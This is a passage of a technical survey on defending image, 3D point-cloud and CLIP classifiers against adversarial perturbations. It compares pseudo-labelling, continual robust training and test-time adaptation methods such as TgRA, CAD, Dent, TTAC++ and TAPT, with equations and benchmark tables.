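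The DeepMind team measured the effect of wrong pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10 by training the labelling network on 500 to 20,000 images, which gave error rates between 7% and 48%. Robust accuracy hardly changed at error rates up to 23%. Even at 48%, the final model was 6.3 points more robust than the best one trained without the unlabeled images. Clean accuracy after ordinary, non-robust training was much more sensitive and fell by about 0.78 points for every point of label error. The team's explanation is that training on unlabeled images mainly helps keep the network's prediction constant within each ball, and an image with the wrong label can still help with that.

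Wrong pseudo-labels do more harm on harder tasks. Wu, Su and colleagues (2024) examined CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, in *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation*. As the share of wrong pseudo-labels grew from 30% to around 50%, clean accuracy fell by around 30% and robustness by around 20%. These are presumably relative losses, because a drop of 20 percentage points would have left almost no robustness on this dataset.

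Wu and colleagues improved the pseudo-labels by replacing the ordinary labelling network with a semi-supervised one, which learns from the unlabeled images as well as the labelled ones. They also softened each pseudo-label and sometimes picked a less likely class, in case the most likely one was wrong. Finally, they kept training the labelling network while the robust model learned from it. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack at 8/255.

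| Source of the pseudo-labels | CIFAR-10, 1% of labels | CIFAR-100, 5% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.68 | 14.47 |
| Semi-supervised training | 48.72 | 22.78 |
| Semi-supervised training, with both further techniques | 49.47 | 23.42 |

Better pseudo-labels account for almost the whole improvement, and the techniques for coping with bad ones add less than a point.

A robust CIFAR-10 network attacked at the usual perturbation budget would get roughly 30% to 50% of its pseudo-labels wrong. At similar error rates, Wu and colleagues saw large losses on CIFAR-100, while the DeepMind team still found a benefit on CIFAR-10. But the errors in both studies were ordinary mistakes on clean images, so neither study shows how well a model can tolerate the wrong labels that successful attacks produce.

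### A non-robust teacher after deployment

Bianchettin and colleagues moved the problem to deployment, where the defender has no labels, no original training data and no robust model to copy. The defender makes two copies of the non-robust network, a teacher and a student. The teacher predicts classes for the unlabeled test images, and the student learns to be robust.

Write $q(x)$ for the teacher's class probabilities and $p_\theta(x)$ for the student's. The obvious way to adapt TRADES is to use the teacher's prediction in place of the true label:

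$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big) \Big]$$

This is the unlabeled version of TRADES whose accuracy fell as $\beta$ increased. Bianchettin and colleagues' own method, teacher-guided robust adaptation (TgRA), uses the teacher in the second term too:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big) \Big]$$

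The student is now trained to match the teacher's prediction on $x$, both at $x$ and at the worst point in the ball around it. The teacher never has to classify a perturbed image, so it doesn't need to be robust. A constant output also no longer minimises the second term, because the teacher gives different predictions for different images.

The two versions differ in their gradients. Let $J(x)$ stand for the derivative of the student's prediction at $x$ with respect to its parameters. The gradient of the second term in label-free TRADES, before multiplying by $\beta$, has two parts:

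$$J(x)^\top \nabla_{p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)\Big|_{p=p_\theta(x)} \;+\; J(x')^\top \nabla_{p'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p'\big)\Big|_{p'=p_\theta(x')}$$

The gradient in TgRA has only one:

$$J(x')^\top \nabla_{p'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p'\big)\Big|_{p'=p_\theta(x')}$$

A two-class example shows why the extra part does damage. Suppose the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.1 on the perturbed one. In label-free TRADES, the derivative with respect to the correct class's score on the perturbed image is $-0.8$, so a gradient step raises that score, as intended. But the derivative with respect to its score on the clean image is $+0.40$, so the same step also lowers the correct class's score on an image the student already classified correctly. With $\beta = 6$, this derivative becomes 2.4.

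The accuracy term should counter this pull, but its gradient starts at zero because the student starts as a copy of the teacher. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the opposing gradient can never exceed 0.9 in magnitude, however far the student drifts. Increasing $\beta$ strengthens the pull but not the opposing gradient. In TgRA, the derivative on the perturbed image is again $-0.8$, but there is no direct pull on the clean prediction. Clean predictions can still change because the student uses the same parameters for both images.

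This analysis explains why the clean accuracy of label-free TRADES fell sharply in the first rounds of training in Bianchettin and colleagues' experiments. It does not establish how robust the student will finally be, or how much of the benefit comes from the fixed teacher. The DeepMind team's loss removes the harmful part of the gradient without a teacher by treating the model's own prediction as constant during each step, although the target still changes between steps. Bianchettin and colleagues did not include such a version among their baselines.

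#### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, Bianchettin and colleagues started with a wide network trained in the standard way. They simulated a new environment by adding noise, blur and colour changes to the images at two strengths, and also tested undistorted images. The student trained for 30 passes over the adaptation images, using a five-step attack at 8/255. The teacher's parameters stayed fixed, but its batch-normalisation statistics were updated on the new images.

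The first experiment took its adaptation images from the CIFAR-10 training set. The second used half of the test set, 5,000 images, for adaptation and measured accuracy on the other half. The ImageNet experiments adapted two networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, on half of the validation images and tested them on the rest, with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD, both in per cent, at $\beta = 6$.

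| Adaptation images | Distortion | TgRA: clean / robust | Label-free TRADES: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training set | None | 88.22 / 46.39 | 79.06 / 45.50 |
| CIFAR-10 training set | Strong | 64.19 / 33.18 | 56.64 / 26.74 |
| Half of the CIFAR-10 test set | None | 73.46 / 28.54 | 66.42 / 13.70 |
| Half of the CIFAR-10 test set | Strong | 42.70 / 16.30 | 31.96 / 2.70 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | None | 64.13 / 33.88 | 64.03 / 29.60 |
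| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Strong | 53.76 / 24.42 | 47.69 / 22.50 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | None | 71.92 / 39.34 | 67.03 / 40.08 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Strong | 64.90 / 32.00 | 58.03 / 30.26 |

TgRA does better in almost every comparison, and its advantage in robustness is largest when the student has only 5,000 new images. It is also less sensitive to $\beta$. On the undistorted training images, raising $\beta$ from 6 to 12 lowered its clean accuracy from 88.22% to 87.89% and raised its robust accuracy from 46.39% to 47.47%. The results on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255 are more mixed. At $\beta = 6$ and without distortion, TgRA with ResNet-50 was more robust than label-free TRADES (16.30% against 13.03%) but slightly less accurate on clean images (56.13% against 57.71%).

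The experiment with the CIFAR-10 training images overstates how well both methods would work at deployment. The teacher had already learned the correct labels of those images, so its predictions on the undistorted versions must have been close to the true labels. The half-test experiment is closer to deployment, and robust accuracy there was 18 points lower. The student's clean accuracy was also low, at 73.46%, compared with about 95% for ordinarily trained wide networks on CIFAR-10. A developer who still has the labelled training data would do better to run adversarial training before deployment, which gave Mądry and colleagues 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy in 2017.

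Bianchettin and colleagues also fine-tuned the same CIFAR-10 network with true labels. On half of the test set without distortion, the most robust supervised method reached 25.54% robust accuracy, while TgRA reached 32.28%. They conclude that labels do not necessarily lead to better adaptation. The comparison is not quite even, because TgRA's figures there match its results at $\beta = 12$, while two of the supervised methods ran at $\beta = 6$. At $\beta = 6$ and with strong distortion, TgRA's robust accuracy was 16.30%, about the same as the 16.20% of DKL, the best tuned supervised method, and DKL's clean accuracy was eight points higher. Some of the supervised runs also look badly tuned. One, with mildly distorted training images, had 82.27% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

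A simpler explanation is that the teacher provides information that the 5,000 labels lack. It learned from 50,000 labelled images, and its probabilities for the new images reflect some of that knowledge. A supervised method that also had to match the teacher might do better than either method alone.

More adaptation data generally helped. On ImageNet at 4/255, increasing the share of the validation set used for adaptation from 50% to 90% raised robust accuracy from 16.84% to 20.90%.

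#### What clean adaptation images leave untested

No attacker had altered the adaptation images. Bianchettin and colleagues added perturbations only when training the student on those images and when testing the finished model. Ordinary attacks are a suitable test because the finished model no longer changes. However, the evaluation used PGD, Square Attack and one other attack instead of the full AutoAttack, so the reported robust accuracies may be somewhat too high.

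The results give little reason to expect TgRA to work on attacked inputs. Its teacher is an ordinary network, and Tao and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified no images correctly under twenty-step PGD. On such inputs, both terms of the objective would train the student towards the attacker's class, and the fixed teacher that keeps TgRA stable on clean images would keep reinforcing the error. If only a few inputs were attacked, the clean ones might outweigh them, but these experiments don't show what proportion would be safe.

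Making 30 passes over a stored collection is also very different from the online setting. Bianchettin and colleagues list continually changing environments as future work.

### Learning a new attack from its definition

In continual adaptive robustness, the defender knows how each new attack works and can apply it to the labelled training images. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* tests giving the deployed model ten more passes of adversarial training each time the defender learns of an attack.

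The main difficulty is that learning the new attack can erase robustness to older ones. The paper bounds the difference between a model's losses under two attacks:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \;\le\; M\,(\bar d_1 + \bar d_2) + D$$

Here $\bar d_1$ is the largest distance the first attack can move an image's list of class scores, averaged over $n$ images, and $\bar d_2$ is the same for the second attack. The constant $M$ measures how fast the loss can change with the scores, and $D$ shrinks as $n$ grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, the model must do about equally well against both. The method therefore penalizes the largest distance the current attack can move the scores.

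In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the defender first knew of an attack that limits the total size of the change to an image. It then learned of one that slightly warps the image, one that changes each colour value by at most 8/255, and one that shifts the image's colours, in that order. Before the defender learned of the warping attack, the penalty raised accuracy against it from 2.08% to 48.23%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.17% to 89.43%.

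The penalty also reduced forgetting. Training on the warping attack alone cut accuracy against the first attack from 69.70% to 45.45%, but with the penalty, accuracy fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly under every attack known so far.

| Attack used in further training | After the 2nd attack | After the 3rd | After the 4th | Hours for the last update |
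|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newest only | 41.05 | 7.95 | 2.49 | 3.11 |
| The newest only, with penalty | 55.04 | 36.66 | 19.20 | 4.24 |
| One known attack per batch | 48.13 | 28.96 | 29.44 | 2.34 |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 55.83 | 35.68 | 34.92 | 3.35 |
| The worst known attack on each image | 51.32 | 35.18 | 36.02 | 8.45 |

Continuing to train on old attacks clearly matters, because training only on the newest one left the model with almost no robustness after four attacks. Using the penalty with one attack per batch gave results close to those from training on the worst attack for each image, in less than half the time. Training a new model from scratch on all four attacks reached 37.44% but took 61 hours, compared with 27 hours for the whole sequence of updates. On the study's two other image datasets, training from scratch gave better results than updating.

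A defender can recover modest robustness within hours, but an attacker who can choose among the four attacks still succeeds on about 65% of images. Recovery also requires someone to work out the attack first, and an attacker has no reason to publish it.

### Learning from a few labelled attacks

A defender might instead collect some attacked images and have people label them. In *Continual Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023) assume that users, web crawlers or a security team supply ten labelled examples per class for each new attack, or 100 images for CIFAR-10. The defender also has the original training data and full knowledge of one initial attack.

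Their system, CAD, keeps the original classifier for clean images and adds a second one for attacked images. Retraining the second classifier on so few examples would overfit, so after the initial training CAD freezes the layers that extract features and adds a set of outputs for each new attack. With ten classes, outputs 0 to 9 belong to the first attack, 10 to 19 to the second, and so on, so output 23 means class 3 under the third attack. CAD reports only the class. To avoid forgetting earlier attacks, CAD stores the average features of each class under each attack and trains on them. A third, small network estimates whether an image looks attacked and weights the two classifiers accordingly.

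On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, CAD adapted to eight new attacks in turn. Its accuracy was between 81.9% and 83.7% under each of the nine attacks and 88.1% on clean images, where the undefended network reached 89.8%. The best adversarially trained model in the comparison reached about 70% under the attacks and 78.8% on clean images.

All nine attacks limited the change to each colour value in the same way, so they were less novel than the term "new attack" implies. In a CIFAR-10 test with more varied attacks, including some that alter only a few pixels, average accuracy over the attacks seen so far fell from 94.5% to 78.2% after eight attacks were added. A version with plentiful labelled examples and no memory limit stayed at 95.2%, so scarce data probably explain much of the decline.

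The bigger reservation is that the attacker knows the original classifier and its training data but not that CAD is protecting it, so the attacks target the original classifier rather than the defended system. CAD also depends heavily on the small network that tells clean images from attacked ones. Without it, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.8% to 55.9%. That network is in effect an attack detector, and Tramèr's argument gives reason to doubt that it would withstand an attacker who tried to deceive it. The accuracies of over 80% show that a few labels help a lot against an attacker who doesn't account for the defence.

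### Buying labels during deployment

CAD relies on being given labelled attacks. On an ordinary stream, the defender would have to decide which images to label. Huzaifa and colleagues study that decision for natural shifts. Their rule for choosing batches compares the number of confident predictions in a batch with that in recent batches, and selects batches more readily when the method has used less than its budget allows.

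Within a chosen batch, the method compares the current model's predictions with those of a running average of its earlier versions. It requests a label for the image on which the two differ most, on the assumption that the model's prediction for that image is still changing and that it can learn most from a correction there. It then trains on that label together with the usual entropy objective. As mentioned earlier, the method had a lower error rate than a rival method with twice as many labels, which suggests that when labels are requested matters about as much as how often.

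Human labels can replace the missing ones, but the defender first needs a way to find the images that need them. A budget of one label for every two batches of 64 covers one image in 128. If 1% of the inputs were attacked and the defender chose images at random, they would label one attack per 12,800 inputs on average, and collecting the 100 that CAD needs for CIFAR-10 would take 1.28 million inputs. Choosing images by how much their predictions have changed might find attacks faster, but it would miss those that the model misclassifies confidently and consistently.

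## Test-time adaptation against attacks prepared in advance

Defenders who cannot get human labels have to adapt to inputs as they arrive. Researchers have proposed ways to do this for image classifiers, 3D scan classifiers, and models that match images with text. Some methods change the model, while others change the image or its accompanying text. The researchers tested these methods mostly against attackers who compute perturbations in advance, without accounting for how the defence will adapt.

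### Why a prepared attack can fail

An attacker fits a perturbation to one particular model. Take the earlier example of a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of the $n$ numbers in an image. An attacker who follows the signs of the weights shifts it by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Suppose the defence then replaces the weights with new ones, $w'$, that all have size $m$, and only a share $a$ of them keep their old sign. The same perturbation now shifts the sum by

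$$\epsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(w_i)\, w'_i = (2a-1)\,\epsilon m n$$

because the changes that now go the wrong way cancel some of the others.

Suppose the clean image's score lies $0.6\,\epsilon m n$ from the decision boundary before and after the update. The prepared attack shifts the old model's score by the full $\epsilon m n$, so it succeeds. If a quarter of the weights change sign, then $a = 0.75$, the same attack shifts the score by only $0.5\,\epsilon m n$, and the new model answers correctly. But the new model is no more robust than the old one, because an attacker who fitted a new perturbation to $w'$ would get the full shift and succeed.

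Changing the image can have the same effect. If the defender shifts the image sideways by one pixel, each part of the perturbation is multiplied by a different weight. The object stays recognisable because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, whereas a perturbation can change sign from one pixel to the next.

Some changes to the model will not stop an attack prepared in advance, because perturbations often work on models other than the one they were made for. The attack on a cloud service described earlier relied on this by using a substitute model.

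### Dent

Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, built the Dent defence, mentioned earlier, on Tent. It handles each batch as follows.

1. Dent receives a batch of 128 images, any of which may be attacked.
2. It makes Tent's update, with new normalisation statistics and one entropy-lowering step on the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$.
3. It repeats step 2, thirty times in the main experiments, and only then answers.
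4. It restores the original parameters before the next batch, so nothing it has learned carries over.

A stronger version, Dent+, learns a separate $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for each image. It also adds a term against collapse, known as information maximisation. In its usual form, for a batch of $B$ images with predictions $\hat y_i$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(\hat y_i) \;-\; H\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\hat y_i\Big)$$

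The first part rewards confidence on each image, and the second rewards variety across the batch. If the model is certain about two images and puts them in the same class, both parts are 0. If it puts them in different classes, the average prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69, so the total falls to $-0.69$. A model that gives every image the same answer therefore no longer has the lowest score. Plain Dent minimises entropy alone and relies on the reset and the small number of adaptable parameters to limit the damage.

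Making a model more confident cannot by itself correct a wrong answer, as the one-number classifier showed. Dent can still help during an attack because the attacker's early attempts usually fail, and Dent then makes the model more confident in the correct answer and moves the image further from the decision boundary. The images in a batch also share normalisation statistics (and, in plain Dent, $\gamma$ and $\beta$), so an update that suits the correctly classified images may change the answers on the others.

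In their main test, Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack against the model while it adapted. The attacker had full access to the model and its updates, but Dent changed the model again after the attacker computed each gradient. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy for Carmon and colleagues' network rose from 59.5% to 74.7% with Dent and to 82.3% with Dent+. The gains were smaller on four networks that Wang and colleagues trained themselves and tested with ten steps of Dent instead of thirty. Robust accuracy rose by 1.2 to 8.0 points, while clean accuracy changed by $-0.3$ to $+1.4$ points.

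They also prepared perturbations on the static model and submitted them to Dent afterwards. The table gives accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack.

| Attack computed on | Model tested | Ordinary network, 1.5/255 | Adversarially trained network, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | Static model | 11.6 | 42.0 |
| Static model | Dent | 82.5 | 50.0 |
| Dent while it adapts | Dent | 21.2 | 50.4 |

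Wang and colleagues interpret the middle row as evidence that the defender benefits from moving last. But for the ordinary network, almost all of the benefit disappears in the bottom row, where the attack used the adapting model. The prepared attack evidently failed because adaptation had changed the model it was designed for, and the adapted model had gained little robustness.

The adversarially trained network shows no such gap, so its improvement of about eight points does not depend on the attacker ignoring Dent altogether. But the attack in the bottom row followed Dent's updates without accounting for the next one, and an attacker who knew Dent's update rule could have used a stronger one.

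For networks without adversarial training, Dent can also blur each image and learn how much blur to apply. A fixed blur raised robust accuracy at 1.5/255 from 8.8% to 25.8% but reduced clean accuracy from 95.6% to 86.2%. Learning the amount over ten adaptation steps gave 45.4% robust and 92.5% clean accuracy, because Dent removed most of the blur when the images were clean. The ten steps took about 26 times as much computation as the static model.

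Dent needs a batch of images, but it can help even when only one of them is attacked. When Wang and colleagues mixed one attacked image with 15 clean ones, Dent still improved on the static model within ten steps. They suspect that the model was already confident about the clean images, so the attacked one had the most influence on the update. Accuracy fell quickly in batches of fewer than ten images when Dent recomputed the normalisation statistics.

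### Runtime Masking and Cleansing

Entropy does not indicate which answer is right. Runtime Masking and Cleansing (RMC), the 2020 defence that handles one input at a time, uses true labels instead. Before each answer, RMC retrains the network on stored training examples that already have labels, so nobody has to label the input. It picks the examples whose features (the numbers inside the network that describe an image) are most similar to those of the input. RMC keeps the updated network for the next input.

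RMC uses the input only to choose which stored examples to train on, so it can correct a wrong answer that a step towards the model's own prediction would reinforce. In the one-number example, the model wrongly assigns the received input $-0.2$ to class $-1$. If the nearest stored example is an input of class $+1$ that the defender has shifted to $-0.2$, two training steps on it correct the answer. If the nearest example is a genuine $-1$ input, training makes the mistake worse. An attack can cause this by changing the features enough that RMC selects the wrong neighbours.

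RMC trains the network for each new input, on top of its training for all earlier inputs, so an attack prepared on the original network is used against a different one. The attacker would have to predict which examples RMC will retrieve and how training on them will change the network. Unlike most test-time methods, RMC requires the original training data, and it has to train the network for every input.

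### TTAC++

*Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces TTAC++, which was developed mainly for natural shifts such as blur but also tried on attacked images. The defender stores less information than with RMC, keeping only the mean and covariance, for each class, of the network's features on the training images. TTAC++ combines these statistics with pseudo-labels.

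1. The current model answers each new image at once. When a batch is complete, TTAC++ adds it to a queue of recent images.
2. TTAC++ makes two altered copies of each image in the queue. One is only flipped or cropped at random, while the other is altered more strongly.
3. If the model is confident about the lightly altered copy, TTAC++ uses that prediction as a pseudo-label and trains the model to give the strongly altered copy the same label.
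4. It groups the images by predicted class, leaving out those with doubtful predictions, and trains the network to bring each group's features closer to the stored statistics for that class.
5. It does the same for all the images taken together, so the doubtful ones still contribute.

For step 4, Su and colleagues describe each class as a Gaussian cloud of features and minimise the divergence between the stored clouds ($s$) and the current ones ($t$):

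$$\sum_k \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathcal{N}(\mu^s_k, \Sigma^s_k)\,\Big\|\,\mathcal{N}(\mu^t_k, \Sigma^t_k)\Big)$$

The stored clouds help prevent collapse. If the model assigned every image to one class, that group would contain cats, ships and trucks, and its features would be unlikely to match those of any single class.

The updated model carries over to later images. With the settings for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, each batch contains 256 images and the queue holds 4,096, so an image stays in the queue for 16 batches. TTAC++ goes through the queue four times per batch, so it can train on each image 64 times.

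To test the method against attacks, Su and colleagues perturbed the CIFAR-10 test images with forty-step PGD at 8/255 and froze them, so later changes to the model could not affect the perturbations. The table shows each method's error rate over one pass through the stream.

| Method | Error on the attacked images (%) |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 93.07 |
| New normalisation statistics only | 81.15 |
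| Tent | 85.14 |
| Pseudo-labels from altered copies only | 40.26 |
| TTAC++, with class statistics inferred from the network's weights | 34.63 |
| TTAC++, with stored class statistics | 26.26 |

Tent did worse than replacing the normalisation statistics alone, as one would expect if it made the model more confident in wrong answers. Training on pseudo-labels brought most of the improvement, even though the model's prediction on a successfully attacked image is always wrong. TTAC++ takes its pseudo-label from a flipped or cropped copy, whereas the attacker fitted the perturbation to the original. Su and colleagues likewise attribute the result to the altered copies smoothing out the adversarial noise. The model can then learn from these better labels and apply what it has learned to later images.

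Matching the class statistics removed another 14 percentage points of error. The error fell to 12.55% when the method could go through the test set several times before answering, but a service that must answer each input immediately cannot do this. With a single pass, the error varied between classes and was 12.6% on cars and 53.5% on cats.

The final accuracy of 73.74% is higher than the 71.07% of the best static network mentioned earlier, but that network faced AutoAttack aimed directly at it. The frozen perturbations were also weaker than they could have been. The unadapted network still classified 6.93% of the images correctly, whereas twenty-step PGD reduced the accuracy of Tao and colleagues' ordinary network to zero. Every image in the stream was attacked, so the test does not show how adaptation affected clean accuracy or how TTAC++ would perform on a mix of clean and attacked images.

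### Purified self-training for 3D point clouds

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a related method on mixed streams in *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time*. A point cloud is a set of points on an object's surface, like those a 3D scanner records. An attacker can fool a classifier by moving the points slightly.

Their method, purified self-training, first uses an existing purification system to reconstruct a cleaner version of each object. One of the two systems they tried, PointDP, does this with a generative model. The method then randomly alters the purified object, trains the classifier on pseudo-labels, and keeps the updated classifier for the next batch. As in TTAC++, a further loss term brings the mean and covariance of the features closer to those of the training data, but here they are matched for all classes together.

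The main change is in how it selects pseudo-labels. A fixed confidence threshold is hard to choose when the attacks keep changing, so the method sets the threshold to the average confidence on the last 512 objects. It also corrects for a preference for particular classes by adjusting the prediction $h(x)$ according to

$$\tilde q(x) \;\propto\; h(x)\cdot\frac{p}{\tilde p}$$

where $p$ gives every class an equal share and $\tilde p$ is the average prediction over the stored objects. With 40 classes, each should have a share of 2.5%. If the model has been giving chairs 5%, the method halves the probability of "chair" and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one.

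This helps when an attack pushes many objects towards one class, but it would distort a stream that really contained many chairs. A new attack that lowers the model's confidence also lowers the moving threshold, so the method keeps learning but may accept more wrong labels.

Lin and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked objects at random. Their attacker knew the classifier's original weights but not the updated ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent for one classifier, CurveNet, with PointDP alone and with self-training added. ModelNet40 has computer-designed objects in 40 classes, and ScanObjectNN has real scans in 15 classes. The attacks could move each coordinate by at most 0.05.

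| Data and attack | PointDP alone: clean / attacked | With self-training: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, PGD | 80.4 / 69.9 | 84.1 / 77.4 |
| ModelNet40, AdvPC | 80.4 / 63.2 | 83.6 / 75.3 |
| ScanObjectNN, PGD | 45.0 / 23.7 | 58.3 / 44.3 |
| ScanObjectNN, AdvPC | 45.0 / 21.5 | 58.0 / 41.5 |

Clean accuracy also improved, which suggests that part of the gain has little to do with attacks. Purification changes the shape of every object, including clean ones, and the classifier had never trained on purified objects. Self-training adapts the classifier to them. But the gains on attacked objects were larger in each case, so the method probably does more than correct this mismatch.

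A harder stream rotated between clean batches and batches from four kinds of attack. Adaptation raised CurveNet's overall accuracy from 73.2% to 81.6% with PointDP and from 72.5% to 79.2% with the other purification system. With the latter, however, accuracy under two of the four attacks fell by 1.8 points each.

Lin and colleagues also used attacks aimed at PointDP's internal features. On ModelNet40, the most damaging of these reduced CurveNet's accuracy to 49.7% with PointDP alone and 63.6% with self-training. These attacks take the purification step into account, so they test it more strongly, but they do not take the classifier updates into account.

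### Reversing the perturbation with a second task

The defender can also leave the classifier as it is and change the received image. Mao and colleagues proposed this in 2021, using a contrastive task to guide the change. In such a task, a network learns to give similar features to two random crops of the same photograph and different features to crops of different photographs. The task needs no labels because a computer can make the crops.

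Mao and colleagues observed that attacks on a classifier also disturb this second task, even though the attacker is not aiming at it. They train a small extra branch for the contrastive task on top of the classifier's features. For a received image $z$, the defence then searches for a correction $r$ that lowers the contrastive loss $L_s$:

$$r^* = \arg\min_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon_v} L_s(z + r)$$

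Here $\epsilon_v$ is the largest change the defender allows. The search uses PGD, much as an attack does, but reduces the loss. The classifier then receives $z + r^*$. Nothing carries over to the next image, so an attacker cannot corrupt the model by sending misleading inputs.

The correction doesn't use the predicted class, so it avoids training on the attacker's label. It helps only if restoring performance on the contrastive task also restores correct classification, much as test-time training depends on a connection between rotation prediction and classification. Mao and colleagues reported better robustness for several adversarially trained models, on datasets ranging from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. The method is well suited to prepared attacks because an attacker who considers only the classifier has no reason to preserve performance on the contrastive task.

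### Test-time prompt tuning for CLIP

CLIP is an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to match images with text. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest phrase. It can therefore handle classes without specific training for them. Adversarial training of such a large model takes a lot of computation and can weaken this general ability, so several groups have tried to defend CLIP at test time.

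*TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) changes the prompt, which here means a small set of learnable vectors that CLIP receives along with the image, the text or both. Before deployment, the method tunes this prompt on labelled ImageNet images with adversarial training, while keeping CLIP's own weights fixed. It also records the mean and variance of CLIP's image features on ImageNet, once with this robust prompt and once with an ordinary one.

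1. It makes 63 randomly cropped or flipped copies of the image, which gives 64 views including the original.
2. It keeps the 10% of views on which CLIP is most confident.
3. It averages CLIP's predictions on these views and computes the entropy of the average, which is low only if the views agree on one class.
4. It measures how far the features of these views lie from each of the two sets of recorded statistics.
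5. It takes one gradient step on the prompt to reduce the entropy and these distances, then classifies the image.
6. It restores the original prompt before the next image.

With equal weight on the two sets of statistics, as in the experiments, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{entropy}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{adv}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{clean}}$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the distance from the statistics with the robust prompt and $L_{\text{clean}}$ the distance from those with the ordinary one.

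The attacker knew the model's architecture and weights and computed the perturbations before TAPT adapted the prompt. With a perturbation limit of 1/255, AutoAttack reduced unprotected CLIP to 0.1% accuracy, averaged over 11 image datasets. In the best-performing design, which used separate prompts for the image and the text, the fixed robust prompt reached 17.2% robust accuracy. TAPT raised this to 53.8% and improved clean accuracy by 10.4 percentage points over the fixed prompt.

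The results on one of these datasets, Caltech101, suggest why the gain is so large. With the fixed prompt, accuracy was 65.3% under hundred-step PGD and 57.1% under the stronger AutoAttack. With TAPT, it was 79.0% and 80.3%, respectively. AutoAttack no longer lowered accuracy more than PGD did, so whatever made its perturbations more effective against the fixed prompt did not transfer to the adapted one.

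TAPT adds about 0.1 to 0.17 seconds per image. Wang and colleagues also tried resetting the prompt less often. Resetting it after every 32 images instead of after each one raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 49.92% to 51.62% but lowered the average on the ten other datasets from 47.85% to 44.50%. Without any resets, accuracy fell to 0.48% on ImageNet and 3.79% on the others. They recommend resetting after every image, partly because attackers could poison a prompt that carries over.

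### Counterattacks for CLIP

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, leave both the model and the prompt unchanged. They found that small random noise changes CLIP's features less on attacked images than on clean ones. With $f(x)$ for the features of image $x$ and $n$ for the noise, they measure the relative change as

$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

They call the low values on attacked images "false stability", as if the attack had trapped the image in a region that small noise cannot move it out of, but larger noise changes the features disproportionately.

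Their defence, the test-time counterattack (TTC), looks for a perturbation that moves the features as far as possible from where they are:

$$\delta_{\text{ttc}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{ttc}}} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|$$

The search requires no label or class prediction. If an attack has moved the features to a misleading place, moving them away from it may lead back to the right class. Moving the features of a clean image could only do harm, so TTC first checks for false stability.

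1. TTC adds random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and computes $\tau$.
2. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, it treats the image as clean and classifies it with the random noise still in place.
3. Otherwise it starts from that noise and takes two gradient steps that increase the distance between the features.
4. It combines the starting noise and the results of the two steps in a weighted average, with weights of about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, and classifies the image with this perturbation.

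TTC carries nothing over from one image to the next. Xing and colleagues tested it on 16 image datasets against ten-step PGD. The attacker knew CLIP's weights and gradients but not what the defender would do to the image. The table gives average accuracy in per cent at an attack budget of 1/255.

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.70 | 61.51 |
| Random noise of up to 4/255 | 3.86 | 61.61 |
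| Averaging over flips and crops | 33.28 | 61.79 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning (PMG-AFT) | 28.76 | 42.30 |
| TTC | 39.17 | 59.75 |

Random noise four times as large as the attack gave almost no protection, so the counterattack needs its gradient steps. But averaging over flips and crops, which uses no gradients, came within six points of TTC on average and beat it on CIFAR-10 by 41.35% to 28.75%, though its results varied much more from run to run. As with TTAC++, changing the geometry of the image was enough to defeat many prepared perturbations.

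The check for false stability worked better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 81.18% both with TTC and with random noise alone, so TTC seems to have left nearly all clean images unchanged after step 2. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 59.34% with random noise to 49.39% with TTC, presumably because many clean images also looked falsely stable.

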